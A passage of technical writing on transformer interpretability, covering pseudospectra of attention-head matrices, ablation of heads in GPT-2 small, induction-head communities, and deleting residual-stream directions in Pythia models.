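Then M = QHQᵀ, and M is zero outside this space. The ε-pseudospectrum of M is the set of numbers z for which the smallest singular value of zI − M is below ε. That singular value is the smaller of |z|, the factor by which zI − M stretches directions outside the space, and the smallest singular value of zI − H. If the head reads from and writes to different subspaces, H has more dimensions than its rank, so it sends some direction to zero. The matrix zI − H stretches that direction by |z|, so its smallest singular value is at most |z|. The pseudospectra of H and M are therefore identical.

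*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* evaluates them by computing one Schur decomposition per matrix and then solving triangular systems at each point z of a grid. The computation per point grows with the square of the dimension, so working with 128 dimensions instead of 768 reduces it by a factor of about 36.

A pseudospectrum can overstate how fragile a head is, because it allows changes that no adjustment of the head's weights could produce. Moving an eigenvalue of N to about 1 requires a second independent row, which raises the rank from one to two. Changes to W_O and W_V keep the rank at one, so the only non-zero eigenvalue is the trace. A change of size 0.1 in the 2 × 2 matrix can move the trace by at most 0.2. Perturbing W_O and W_V directly and recomputing the eigenvalues avoids this problem.

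### Ablation for importance

In Li's contest, no measure of a head's attention pattern or QK matrix predicted how much removing the head would damage the model, so claims about importance require an intervention. The simplest intervention sets the head's value vectors to zero. In the TransformerLens demonstration, doing this to one layer-0 head of GPT-2 small raised the loss on a short text from 4.00 to 5.45. Unlike mean ablation, zeroing also removes the constant part of the head's output, which later layers may rely on.

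Removing heads one at a time can miss heads that compensate for one another. Wang used the composition scores to divide GPT-2 small's heads into communities, one of which contained 30 heads, including all five known induction heads. Wang then measured how much better the model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears. Fixing the outputs of the five induction heads at their averages removed 60.8 percent of this gain. Fixing all 30 heads removed 94.7 percent, even though the other 25 had almost no effect individually. For random sets of 30 heads with the same number in each layer, the median was 1.9 percent.

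A deletion's effect on ordinary text also matters. Wang found that deleting two particular directions in the residual stream destroys 82 to 96 percent of the gain in six models, while deleting two random directions does almost nothing. But the deletion raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 in GPT-2 small and by 8.6 in Pythia-6.9B, so induction in Pythia-6.9B may have failed as part of a general breakdown.
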